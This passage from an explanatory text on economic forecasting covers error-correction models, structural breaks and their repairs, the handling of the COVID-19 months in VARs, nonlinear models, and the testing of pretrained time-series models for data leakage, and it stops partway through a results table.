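Allen and Fildes concluded that forecasters should start with a general model and use the tests to simplify it. The totals overstate the strength of the evidence, because a single study dominates each of two rows. A study of the Norwegian economy by Øyvind Eitrheim and colleagues supplied 43 of the 49 series in the third row. It compared the Norwegian central bank's large model, which had error-correction equations, with versions in differences, and error correction won on 31 series and lost on 12. The other studies in that row split four to two. In the second row, 12 of the 21 wins for levels came from one study of American wheat prices. Without that study, the tests win by 21 to 9.

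The table still supports using long-run relations for short-horizon forecasts. Error correction beat differencing more often than not, and most of the forecasts were one step ahead, where theory predicts a gain. When researchers found no long-run relation, differencing beat the tested model on eight of ten series, as theory also predicts.

The gain depends partly on choosing correctly between logarithms and raw numbers. Chao, Corradi and Swanson (2001), in *Data Transformation and Forecasting in Models with Unit Roots and Cointegration*, found in simulations that error-correction models forecast better than VARs in differences when the forecaster transformed the data correctly, but not otherwise, even if the true system was cointegrated. One reason is that unit-root and cointegration tests fail on wrongly transformed data.

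The other problem is that a textbook relation may fit the data only after adjustment. For their 1997 model, Hoffman and Rasche tested whether the gap between US inflation and the federal funds rate was stationary from 1956 to 1996. The Dickey–Fuller statistic was −2.65, not negative enough to reject a unit root. It became −3.75 once they allowed the average gap to shift in late 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed how it operated. They accepted the relation on that basis, but a forecaster in 1978 could not have allowed for the shift.

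### Why central banks keep error-correction equations

Staff at the Federal Reserve Board build their main forecast largely by judgement. They use FRB/US, a model of the American economy that dates from 1996, to work out how that forecast would change if, for example, interest rates stayed higher for longer. Diebold considered such models an important step forward, although he thought their theory was still largely that of the older systems of equations.

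Many of the main equations in FRB/US are an extended form of error correction. Households have a target level of consumption that depends on their wealth and the income they expect over their lives, and firms have similar targets for prices, investment and hours of work. Changing plans quickly is costly, so they move towards the target gradually. In a simplified form, the equation is

Δyₜ = a₀ × (y*ₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₁) + a₁ × Δyₜ₋₁ + (expected future changes in y*) + eₜ

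where y* is the target. The first term is ordinary error correction. The expectations term lets people act before the target moves, for example by spending more as soon as they learn of a tax cut that starts next year. It also keeps the cost of adjusting separate from what people expect, which is a partial answer to Lucas's criticism that coefficients change with policy. ECB-BASE, the model of the euro area that the European Central Bank introduced in 2019, uses equations of the same kind.

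The error-correction term keeps the variables in a long scenario consistent with their long-run relation. In the British-style consumption equation from earlier, spending responds by half of any percentage change in income at once and by the full amount in the long run. If households normally spend 90% of their income and a permanent tax cut raises it from 100 to 102, consumption eventually rises from 90 to 91.8 and saving from 10 to 10.2. Without the error-correction term, consumption stops at 90.9 and saving rises to 11.1. Households would then save an extra 0.9 every year indefinitely, although nothing had made them thriftier, and their growing wealth would not affect their spending. A one-quarter strike would also have a permanent effect on spending, unless the forecaster offset it by hand.

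These advantages hardly show up in a table of RMSEs for output or inflation. Over one or two years, the two consumption paths differ by less than the typical forecast error. A central bank that wants to know a policy's effects after ten years needs the long-run relation, even if an ARIMA model would forecast next year's output just as well. But the error-correction term also pulls the forecast back towards the old equilibrium after the true one has moved.

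## Why do these models fail after a sudden change, and what repairs help?

Differencing removes a unit root, but the process that generates the data can still change. Suppose output grows by 2% a year on average for 40 years and then by 1%. A model that forecasts growth from the average of the whole sample will forecast too much growth for years, even though the growth rate has no unit root. All four families of model assume that this process stays constant, so all are vulnerable to such changes.

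Clements and Hendry spent much of the 1990s working out which changes do the most harm. They explain the basis of the resulting theory in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008). It assumes that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly. Older theory assumed that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays much the same. If so, the model that fits the past best should forecast best, averaging it with other models should not help, and judgement should help only a forecaster with advance news, such as a planned tax change. Hendry and Clements argue in *Economic Forecasting* (2001) that the record contradicts all of this.

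### Which changes do the most damage?

Hendry and Clements list nine sources of forecast error. Six come from specifying the means and trends wrongly, estimating them badly, or having them change, and from the same three problems with the other coefficients. The remaining three are errors in the data, changes in the variance of the shocks, and the build-up of ordinary shocks over the forecast horizon. From algebra, simulations and data, they conclude that changes in means and trends cause most systematic failures.

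The algebra is simple for a one-lag autoregression. Call the old coefficient ρ and the old mean μ, and suppose they change to r and m just after the forecast. If the latest value is y, the error h periods ahead is

(rʰ − ρʰ)(y − μ) + (1 − rʰ)(m − μ) + future shocks

The first term is the effect of the change in the coefficient. It depends on y − μ, which is positive about as often as it is negative, so it averages zero. It also fades at long horizons because both powers shrink. The second term is the effect of the location shift. It has the same sign in every forecast and grows with the horizon until it equals the whole shift.

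Suppose the shocks have a variance of 1 and the coefficient drops from 0.75 to 0.25 while the mean stays at 0. Once the series has settled into its new pattern, the old model's one-period forecasts have an average squared error of 1.27 instead of 1. Four periods ahead, the outdated coefficient adds only 0.10 to the average squared error. A change in a coefficient does more harm if it moves the mean. For example, if the intercept stays at 1, a drop in the coefficient from 0.75 to 0.5 lowers the mean from 4 to 2.

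Hendry and Clements add that the usual tests easily detect a shift in a long-run mean but often miss a change in dynamics. These harder-to-detect changes do the least harm to forecasts, but they can do great harm to policy advice, which relies on the slopes.

### A mean that moves from 0 to 4

The autoregression yₜ = 0.75yₜ₋₁ + eₜ has a mean of 0 and shocks of variance 1. If its mean moves to 4 and settles there, the true equation becomes yₜ = 1 + 0.75yₜ₋₁ + eₜ. A forecaster who still uses the old equation when the series is at 4 forecasts 3 for the next period and 1.27 for four periods ahead. These forecasts keep being too low on average, while the no-change forecast is right on average.

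| Periods ahead | Old model's forecast from 4 | Old model: squared error, no shift | Old model: squared error, after the shift | No-change: squared error, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.56 | 4.63 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 2.06 | 9.53 | 3.13 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.26 | 15.22 | 4.11 |

Without a shift, the no-change forecast's average squared error is 14% higher than the model's one period ahead and 82% higher eight periods ahead. With the shift, the old model's average squared error is 75% higher than the no-change forecast's one period ahead and more than three times as high four periods ahead.

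Neither method can predict the shift. In the period when the mean changes, the series moves a quarter of the way to 4, so both forecasts are 1 too low on average. The old model then stays 1 too low in every period, while the no-change forecast is 0.75 too low in the next period, then 0.56, then 0.42. The no-change forecast therefore helps only after the change, and its advantage grows gradually.

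Hendry and Clements use this to explain the results of the forecasting competitions, in which exponential smoothing often did as well as more elaborate methods. They think the successful methods won because they adapted quickly, and that most of them just happened to be simple. A straight line fitted through time, for example, is also simple but forecasts badly. This explanation fits the evidence, but so does the explanation that noise in estimated coefficients makes elaborate models less accurate. Hendry and Clements also mention a result that fits their explanation less well, a large 1999 comparison by Stock and Watson in which no-change forecasts did relatively poorly. Shifts as large as the one in the example probably do not happen often enough to make no-change the best rule for most series.

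### Why error-correction models are exposed

An error-correction model keeps forecasting a return to the old long-run relation after that relation has shifted. The gap in the earlier consumption model follows the same equation as this example, so if the normal spending share rises from 90% to about 93.7%, consumption averages 4% above the old relation. Every quarter, the model forecasts that consumption will fall 1% by the next quarter and 2.7% over a year if income stays the same. A VAR in changes forecasts no fall. Hendry and Clements point out that the error-correction model forecasts a decline just when the data have jumped up.

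Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows that an error-correction model and a VAR in changes have the same average error when the equilibrium mean shifts after the forecast is made. For forecasts made after the shift, the error-correction model's average error stays the same, while the VAR's is usually smaller. Cointegration therefore improves forecasts only while the equilibrium mean is constant.

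Which method forecasts better also depends on the horizon. According to Hendry and Clements, the Norwegian study that supplied most of the error-correction comparisons in Allen and Fildes's count found that crude extrapolation was more accurate than the central bank's model up to four quarters ahead, but less accurate at twelve. Crude extrapolation adapts to shifts that have already happened, but its error variance grows faster with the horizon.

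Hendry also shows that a forecaster who includes the true causes of a variable can forecast less accurately than one who ignores them. In his example, gross national product (GNP) depends on the exchange rate until a regime change, such as the collapse of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, and on a different variable afterwards. Suppose an economist regresses GNP on both variables, using 80 periods from the old regime and 20 from the new. On average, the regression gives the exchange rate 64% of its old effect, although it now has none, and gives the other variable 36% of its true effect. Swings in the exchange rate therefore move the forecast but not GNP. The no-change forecast, which ignores both variables, is right on average after the switch.

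He sees one way for systems of equations to recover, which he calls co-breaking. A shift can change each variable but leave some combinations of them unaffected. If income growth slows from 2% to 1% a year and consumption growth slows with it, the gap between them keeps its old mean. A forecaster can then trust the equation for the gap and repair only the forecast of growth.

### How common are such changes?

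In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994, journal version 1996), Stock and Watson tested 76 monthly postwar US series for instability. They fitted an autoregression to each series and a two-variable equation to each of the 5,700 ordered pairs, and found widespread instability in both. They then compared out-of-sample forecasts from 16 models, some with fixed coefficients and others that adapted over time. The adaptive models had only limited success in improving on the fixed ones.

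The two findings are compatible because a statistical test can detect changes too small to matter for forecasts, and a model that adapts to every surprise also adapts to noise. Still, the result weakens any claim that forecasters should always use adaptive methods.

### What each repair costs

The table shows how some common repairs perform on the series whose mean moves from 0 to 4. It gives the average squared error one period ahead, assuming known coefficients.

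| Forecast | No shift | After the series settles at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| No-change | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Old model plus its latest error | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Old model plus the average of its last four errors | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of old model and no-change | 1.04 | 1.29 |

Adding a model's recent errors to its forecast is called intercept correction. The Wharton forecasters were already using it in the 1960s, without the theoretical justification that Hendry gives. The corrected forecast's error is the difference between two successive errors of the original model, so any constant bias cancels. However, the error variance doubles, because the forecast now includes the last period's shock. In the example, the added variance equals the squared bias removed, so the correction neither helps nor hurts. If the mean had moved to 8, the old model's mean squared error would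 be 5 and the corrected model's would still be 2. Averaging the last four errors reduces the noise, but it takes four periods to remove the whole bias.

Intercept correction also fails if the latest error came from a one-off event. After a strike, the correction carries the lost output into a quarter when the factories are open again. A forecaster could wait until a statistical test finds a break, but repeated testing produces false alarms. Someone who runs a 5% test every quarter in an unchanged economy has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in five years, if the tests are independent. Hendry and Clements mention tests that control the chance of a false alarm over the whole sequence, but expect them to miss more true breaks.

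Forecasting from differences gives similar protection, and differencing twice also protects against a change in the trend. Hendry warns that such forecasts may "over-insure", because they follow the data and never predict any development of interest. They also leave out any effect of policy, so he and Clements conclude that winning a forecasting contest is not enough to make a model suitable for policy work. In their view, a forecast failure by itself does not discredit a policy model either.

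A shorter estimation window discards data from before the shift. Suppose the mean moved from 0 to 4 twenty periods ago. The average is then about 0.8 over the last 100 observations, about 2 over the last 40 and about 4 over the last 20. But a shorter window also makes the coefficients noisier. By the earlier rule for extra coefficients, which Elliott and Timmermann (2016) derive for linear regression in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, estimating 10 coefficients raises the error variance by 10% with 100 observations, 25% with 40 and 50% with 20. The rule understates the increase in samples as short as 20 observations.

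Of the repairs in the table, averaging forecasts from different models loses the least accuracy when nothing has changed (4%), and it removes most of the damage when something has. Elliott and Timmermann argue that all forecasting models are misspecified and that almost no method is best in every situation, so combining several methods usually makes more sense than searching for a single best one. Averaging works less well if the models share a fault. For example, two error-correction models with the same outdated long-run relation will both be wrong in the same direction.

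### Letting coefficients and volatility drift

Economists can also build change into the model. In a VAR with drifting coefficients, each coefficient equals its previous value plus a small shock, and the estimates move a little after every observation. In 2005, Primiceri published an influential version in which the variances of the errors in the VAR equations also drift.

The drawback is easiest to see with a single mean. If the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards each new observation, it covers about half of a location shift in three periods. When there is no shift and the observations are independent, the forecast error variance is 11% higher than it would be with a known, fixed mean, because the estimate follows the noise. A three-variable VAR with two lags has 21 coefficients that can all drift, so the economist has to impose a prior that keeps the drift small, which makes the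 model slow to adapt to a sudden change.

Changing volatility, which economists call stochastic volatility, mainly affects the forecast ranges. Suppose the shocks had a standard deviation of 1 for half of the sample and 0.5 for the other half. A constant-variance model estimates a standard deviation of about 0.79 for both halves. Its nominal 95% range contains the outcome about 88% of the time in the turbulent half and almost always in the calm half. A model with changing volatility can widen the range in turbulent periods and narrow it in calm ones. It also gives turbulent periods less weight when it estimates the coefficients.

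In *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) cite Clark (2011) and D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2013) as evidence that stochastic volatility made both the central forecasts and the forecast ranges of Bayesian VARs more accurate. D'Agostino and his co-authors also let the coefficients drift, and their model predicted US inflation better than fixed-coefficient VARs and the no-change forecast did. Carriero and colleagues nevertheless keep the coefficients fixed, which they describe as common and so far successful in forecasting. The case for letting volatility change seems stronger than the case for letting coefficients drift, especially given Stock and Watson's results.

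### What the spring of 2020 did to VARs

Between March and April 2020, US payroll employment fell by about 15%, nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly fall. Unemployment rose by 10 percentage points to 14.7%, while real income rose by about 12% because of government payments. No VAR fitted to earlier data could have predicted these changes. They could also distort every later forecast, because those months would stay in the estimation sample.

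Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, measured the problem by fitting a monthly VAR of US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices to data from December 1988 to May 2020. They multiplied the usual shocks by a separate scale factor in each of the last three months and estimated the factors from the data. The estimates were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May.

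Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, and a shock of 70 standard deviations has a square of 4,900. April 2020 alone therefore adds about 13 times as much to the sum as the 375 ordinary months combined. Even if the other coefficients stayed the same, the estimated standard deviation of the shocks would be about four times too large. In practice the coefficients also change to fit the extreme months. When Lenza and Primiceri treated the three months as ordinary data, the prior became much looser and the estimated responses to an unemployment shock exploded.

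Their remedy is to divide each month's data by its scale factor and then estimate the VAR in the usual way. This gives April 2020 a weight of 1/4,900. The estimated responses were very similar to those from a VAR that dropped the three months, so dropping them does little harm to the coefficients.

Dropping the pandemic months does affect the forecast ranges. A VAR estimated without them assumes that future shocks will be as small as those before the pandemic, and Lenza and Primiceri found its ranges too narrow, especially for consumption. In their model, the scale factor returns slowly to 1. Under their prior, its excess over 1 shrinks by about 20% a month, so the factor falls from 20 in May to 16 in June and about 5 in December 2020. With data ending in May, this path came entirely from the prior. They wrote in 2020 that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the published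 version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it may do so.

### Seventeen months of forecasts in real time

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested the simplest approach, which was to end the estimation sample in January 2020 and make no judgemental adjustments. They used an existing VAR with eight monthly and three quarterly US variables and published its forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021.

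In its first forecasts, at the end of April, the VAR predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%, but GDP fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. The median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs, was much closer on GDP. Those forecasters had an extra week or two, and they could use what they knew about lockdowns.

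A month later the VAR was too pessimistic. It forecast that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP had recovered by then. Ending the estimation sample early had protected the coefficients, but every forecast still started from the latest data. If a series is 15% below normal and the coefficient is 0.9, the forecast is still 8% below normal after six months, whether or not the economist used the latest value to estimate the 0.9. The VAR applied the persistence of ordinary recessions to a fall that reversed unusually quickly at first. Using the whole sample made the forecast far worse, and in the May run that did so, the median forecast for fourth-quarter GDP fell to more than 40% below its starting level.

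From July 2020 the forecasts improved sharply and were about as accurate as the survey's. The VAR predicted that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level in the second half of 2021, which was closer to the outcome than the median professional forecast. Schorfheide and Song concluded that forecasters should drop March to June 2020 from the estimation sample and keep everything after that. They also tried Lenza and Primiceri's scaling in 2021. The central forecasts were similar, but the forecast ranges were unreasonably wide because the estimated scale factor fell too slowly.

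These forecasts were published in advance, which is rare. But they cover only 17 starting dates in one episode, and because the sample was so short, Schorfheide and Song compared the forecasts by inspecting graphs instead of computing RMSEs.

Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* gives each pandemic month its own dummy variable and uses a prior to control how much of that month's movement the dummy absorbs. Dropping the months is the extreme case, in which the dummies absorb everything and the months have no influence on the estimates. The best setting in his exercise discounted most of the information from the pandemic, but not all of it.

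### Outliers or lasting turbulence?

Carriero and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for the next crisis, when forecasters might not know which months to drop. They used 16 monthly US variables with 12 lags and compared several treatments of the shock variance. With data up to April 2020, these were the median forecasts of payroll growth for May, at annual rates:

| Model | Forecast for May 2020 |
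|---|---|
| Constant variance | −136% |
| Stochastic volatility | −17.8% |
| Stochastic volatility with outliers | −20.1% |

The constant-variance forecast implies a further fall of about 11% in a single month. Employers actually added more than two million jobs in May, so all three forecasts had the wrong sign, but the last two had much smaller errors.

The weakness of ordinary stochastic volatility is that it treats every change in volatility as lasting, because the logarithm of each variance follows a random walk. After April 2020, the model's estimate of the volatility of payroll growth jumped from below 10 to almost 60, and its forecasts projected that level forward. Its forecast ranges were often wider than those of the constant-variance model.

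The outlier version adds a temporary scale factor for each variable. The factor is usually 1, but it occasionally jumps to between 2 and 20 for a single month. The preferred model also allows smaller, more frequent jumps. In its estimates, total volatility in April was about 90, but most of this came from an outlier, and the lasting part never rose above about 12. Its forecast ranges were therefore much narrower than those from ordinary stochastic volatility.

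They also tested the models on 1975–2017, which matters because a method designed for one crisis may do badly in normal times. The outlier model did modestly better than ordinary stochastic volatility, mainly in its forecast ranges, while the central forecasts were nearly the same. Ordinary stochastic volatility fitted the calm years 1985–2007 best. Treating extreme months as missing gave sensible central forecasts but generally very narrow ranges, and it fitted the pandemic period much worse than the other versions with changing volatility.

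Dropping four months of data gives central forecasts nearly as good as those from the elaborate models, with no extra work. The elaborate models are worth the effort when the forecast range matters, or when it is not yet clear whether a surprise is an outlier. None of these remedies deals with a location shift. They reduce the influence of extreme data, which is the right response if the mean has not moved, but after a shift the forecaster needs the latest data.

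### The inflation that followed

Inflation in 2021 was a case of this second kind. In October and December 2020, Schorfheide and Song's VAR and the professional survey both forecast that US inflation would stay near 2% throughout 2021. Consumer prices rose by about 7% over the year. Even with carefully cleaned coefficients, a VAR forecasts that inflation will return to its usual rate, and it cannot predict shortages or a war.

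Annual inflation in Britain rose quickly from mid-2021 and exceeded 9% in 2022. The Bank of England's forecasts were so far out that it commissioned a review by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the errors but blame the rest on slow reactions.

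Their argument relies on the pattern of the errors. Suppose a model has inflation returning to 2% with a coefficient of 0.75, but inflation starts to climb by 1 point each period, from 2 to 3 to 4 to 5. The model's one-period forecasts are 2, 2.75 and 3.5, so its errors are 1, 1.25 and 1.5. After a single location shift, the errors would have the same average size each period. Errors that share a sign and keep growing suggest that the trend has changed, and the forecaster can use them to estimate the new trend. Castle and colleagues found that detecting the break quickly and updating the model would have produced substantially better forecasts than the Bank's. *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (2026) develops the method further.

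However, a forecaster who extends the new trend will overshoot when inflation turns, as it did in Britain. The researchers also tested the method on an episode they chose because the original forecasts had failed, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms in quiet years.

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, was more favourable to the Bank, finding that its inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large recent errors. Both results can be right because Coroneo compared the Bank with standard rules, which also failed to predict the shocks, while Castle and colleagues compared it with a method designed for broken trends. Beating the usual benchmarks does not show that a forecaster responded as quickly as the data allowed.

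The same dispute now extends to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose forecasts underlie the British government's tax and spending plans. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?*, argue that its model, built in the 1970s, needs an overhaul after persistent errors in forecasting growth, productivity and inflation. An intercept correction would remove much of any persistent bias without a new model, so the errors alone do not show how much of the existing model the OBR should replace.

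## When do straight-line models fall short, and do nonlinear and learned models do better?

Intercept corrections, shorter samples and drifting coefficients all leave a model linear on any given date, with the same weights on past values whether the economy is booming or shrinking. Linear models describe some behaviour badly. Output tends to fall quickly in a recession and rise slowly in an expansion, but in a linear model with symmetric shocks the two are mirror images. Traders ignore a price gap between two cities until it exceeds the cost of shipping, but in a linear error-correction model the same share of every gap closes each period. Central banks can barely take interest rates below zero, because savers can switch to cash, but a linear autoregression has no lower limit and can forecast a rate of −3%.

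### Logarithms and other transformations

Transforming the data first solves some of these problems. A firm that grows by 5% a year adds 5 to sales of 100 and 50 to sales of 1,000, so no fixed yearly change fits its whole history. The yearly change in the logarithm of sales is always about 0.049, so a linear model fits. Logarithms do not help with recessions or thresholds, and they work badly for interest rates near zero, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts the same as one from 4% to 8%.

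In 1964 Box and the statistician David Cox proposed a family of transformations that includes the logarithm:

(y^λ − 1)/λ

With λ = 1 the data keep their shape, and as λ approaches 0 the formula becomes the logarithm. Values in between have an intermediate effect. Suppose a series has gone from 100 to 121 to 144. With λ = 0.5 the transformed values are 18, 20 and 22. If the forecaster assumes that the latest transformed change will repeat, the next value is 24, which converts back to 169.

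| Transformation | Forecast 1 period ahead | Forecast 5 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 1) | 167 | 259 |
| λ = 0.5 | 169 | 289 |
| Logarithm (λ = 0) | 171 | 344 |

The choice of λ hardly affects forecasts one period ahead but matters a great deal at long horizons, and a short sample seldom shows clearly which λ is right. Harold Nelson and Granger estimated λ for 21 economic series in 1979 and found that the transformed data did not give consistently better forecasts than the raw data. The transformed series were also rarely close to normally distributed, although the usual way of estimating λ assumes that they are. Most economists have since taken logarithms of trending series by convention rather than estimating λ.

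### Threshold models

Howell Tong, a statistician, developed threshold autoregressions in the late 1970s. They use one linear equation when the series is above some value and another when it is below. For example:

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + eₜ if yₜ₋₁ is above 0

yₜ = 0.3yₜ₋₁ + eₜ if yₜ₋₁ is 0 or below

If y is output relative to its normal level, booms fade slowly and slumps end fast. After a value of 4 the forecast is 3.6, and after −4 it is −1.2. A linear model with a compromise slope of 0.6 would forecast 2.4 and −2.4, which are both too low by 1.2.

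Forecasting two periods ahead takes more care than in a linear model, because putting the average next value into the rule can give the wrong forecast. Suppose the latest value is 0 and each shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The next value is then +1 or −1, which averages 0, and putting 0 into the rule gives a two-period forecast of 0. But the value after that averages 0.9 if the next value is +1 and −0.3 if it is −1, so the correct forecast is the average of these two, 0.3.

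| Periods ahead | Correct forecast | Forecast from putting averages into the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0 |

In a linear model, forecasting from the average next value gives the same result as averaging the forecasts from all possible next values, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. In a model with a threshold, the two can differ, so the forecaster has to average over all possible paths, in practice by simulating thousands of them. A floor on interest rates requires the same averaging. Suppose a model without a floor forecasts −0.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Cutting the forecast off at zero gives 0%, but the average outcome is about 0.2%, because the actual rate can turn out above zero and not below it.

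To estimate a threshold model, the economist tries many possible thresholds, splits the data at each one, fits both equations by least squares and keeps the split with the smallest sum of squared errors. Tong and K. S. Lim applied the method in 1980 to the sunspot series that Yule had modelled. Sunspot numbers rise faster than they fall, a pattern that Yule's linear equation cannot reproduce.

Splitting the sample by regime leaves less data for each equation. If a sample of 160 quarters contains 24 in recession, estimating five coefficients for the recession equation raises its forecast error variance by roughly 21%, by the earlier rule for extra coefficients. Estimating five coefficients in a single equation for all 160 quarters raises the variance by about 3%. Splitting the sample therefore improves forecasts only if the two regimes differ substantially.

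In 1997 Nathan Balke and Thomas Fomby extended cointegration to cases where two series are pulled back together only when the gap between them exceeds a threshold. Suppose the price of wheat in two cities can differ by up to 5 before shipping becomes profitable, and trade then removes half of any excess each week. If the gap is 3, no one ships wheat and the best forecast is that it stays at 3. If the gap is 9, the excess is 4, so the forecasts for the next three weeks are 7, 6 and 5.5. A linear error-correction model estimates one speed of adjustment for both cases, so it wrongly predicts that the small gap will shrink and usually underestimates how fast the large one will. Balke and Fomby found that ordinary cointegration tests could generally still detect such a relation, since the gap cannot move far beyond the threshold for long. They suggested testing for cointegration first and then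 for a threshold.

### Recessions as hidden states

In Tong's model an observed value determines which equation applies, but in the model James Hamilton published in 1989 the state of the economy is not observed directly. The economy switches at random between expansion and recession, and the forecaster infers from the data which one is more likely. Hamilton estimated that postwar US output grew by an average of about 1.2% a quarter in expansions and shrank by about 0.4% a quarter in recessions. An expansion had about a 90% chance of lasting another quarter, and a recession about 75%. Hamilton did not use the official recession dates to estimate the model, yet the dates it produced matched them closely.

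Suppose the forecaster knows that the economy is in recession. Expected growth is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0% next quarter, 0.26% the quarter after and 0.43% the one after that, approaching a long-run mean of 0.74%. The gap from the mean shrinks by 35% each quarter, just as in a linear autoregression with a coefficient of 0.65.

The nonlinearity therefore comes only from inferring the current state. With no data on growth, a forecaster would put the chance of recession at its long-run average of 29%. If the latest growth figure is then zero, the chance rises to about 55%, assuming shocks have a standard deviation of 0.77, Hamilton's estimate. The table compares these forecasts with those of the best one-lag linear model for data of this kind. The table's forecasts leave out the four lags that Hamilton also included.

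| Latest quarterly growth | Next quarter, switching model | Next quarter, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0% | 0.00% | −0.09% |
| 0.0% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| 1.2% | 0.99% | 0.88% |
| 3.0% | 1.04% | 1.43% |

Hamilton's model and a linear model give forecasts that differ by about 0.1 points or less, except after unusually fast growth. Ordinary shocks are at least seven times as large, so even if Hamilton's model were exactly right, its point forecasts would be only slightly more accurate. The model is more useful for estimating the probability that a recession has begun.

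### Nonlinear models on real data

Stock and Watson (1999) compared 49 forecasting methods on 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996. They forecast one, six and twelve months ahead, using only data from before each forecast date. The nonlinear methods were small neural networks and smooth transition autoregressions, whose slopes change gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. The best single method was an ordinary autoregression that used a unit-root test to decide whether to difference the data. Averaging its forecasts with those of other methods improved on it.

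The calculations above suggest why the nonlinear models gained so little. Even when the true relationship is nonlinear, the nonlinearity often changes the forecast by much less than the typical shock, and the extra coefficients add noise. Recessions, where the gains should be largest, are also rare. Flexible models can fail badly outside the range of their data, because the sample has no observations there from which to estimate the curve.

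How the economist specifies the model also matters. Stock and Watson applied the same fixed list of specifications to every series. In 2005 Timo Teräsvirta, Dick van Dijk and Marcelo Medeiros specified a model for each of 47 monthly series from the G7 economies and updated the specification as data arrived. Their smooth transition models generally forecast better than linear autoregressions. The case against nonlinear models is therefore weaker than Stock and Watson's 1999 result alone implies, though it still holds for economists who don't tailor the specification to each series.

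### Learning from many series at once

All these models learn from a single series or a small group. Machine-learning forecasters gained ground when they started to fit one model to thousands of series together, so that each coefficient is estimated from much more data. The change showed in the later rounds of Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which simple methods had long dominated. The 2018 round, M4, had 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won it with a hybrid that used exponential smoothing for each series' level and seasonal pattern and a neural network, trained across series, for the rest. Its error was almost 10% below that of the benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. The six entries that used machine learning alone were all less accurate than the benchmark.

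In the 2020 M5 competition, teams forecast the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. The leading entries used decision trees fitted in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier trees. The best entry beat the strongest benchmark, again a form of exponential smoothing, by more than 20%, but fewer than one in ten of the roughly 5,500 teams beat that benchmark.

The M5 result is weak evidence about forecasting inflation or output. A retailer has thousands of similar series, along with prices and promotions that explain much of the variation, while a macroeconomist has perhaps a hundred series, each a few hundred months long, that all reflect the same few recessions.

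### Pretrained models

Technology companies have since extended the idea by training large neural networks, each on a vast collection of series from many fields, and releasing them with fixed coefficients. The user supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without estimating anything. Examples are Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos.

Most of these models use attention, which *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes as combining transformed past observations with weights that depend on the observed window. A vector autoregression gives last month's inflation the same weight in every forecast. An attention model scores how relevant each stretch of the past is to the current one, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, where the first is e²/(e²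 + e + 1). Because the scores and weights change with the recent data, the model can behave like one autoregression in calm times and like another in a crisis, without anyone specifying a threshold.

Patterns from other fields may not carry over to economics. Moirai was trained on 27 billion observations, but Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing BISTRO* that roughly 0.1% of them are economic and financial data.

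### Two kinds of data leakage

Testing these models on past data is harder than testing an autoregression because their forecasts can use information that a forecaster could not have had at the time, a problem called data leakage. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage.

One problem with testing pretrained models is that their training data may include the outcomes they are asked to forecast. In an ordinary out-of-sample test, the economist estimates an autoregression on data up to December 2008 and forecasts January 2009. Developers train a pretrained model once, perhaps in 2024, on data that may include all of 2009. Giving the model only the figures up to December 2008 does not remove the effect of later data on its coefficients. Text models have the same problem. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of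 St. Louis found that a language model's inflation forecasts were more accurate than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. But the text used to train such models includes articles about later inflation.

Data revisions can also give a model information it should not have, because the latest version of a statistic includes numbers that did not exist when the forecast would have been made. Croushore and Stark found that using revised data made little difference to the accuracy of a simple autoregression for output. If that holds more widely, leaked outcomes are a bigger problem than revisions.

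### Pretrained models against Bayesian VARs

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024, since revised) compared six pretrained models with econometric ones on 120 monthly US series, over a test period of 1985 to 2019. The table shows each model's RMSE relative to that of a one-lag autoregression, for the median series and, one month ahead, for the model's worst series. The factor model extends each series' autoregression with a weighted average that summarises the movements of all the series.

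| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.10 |
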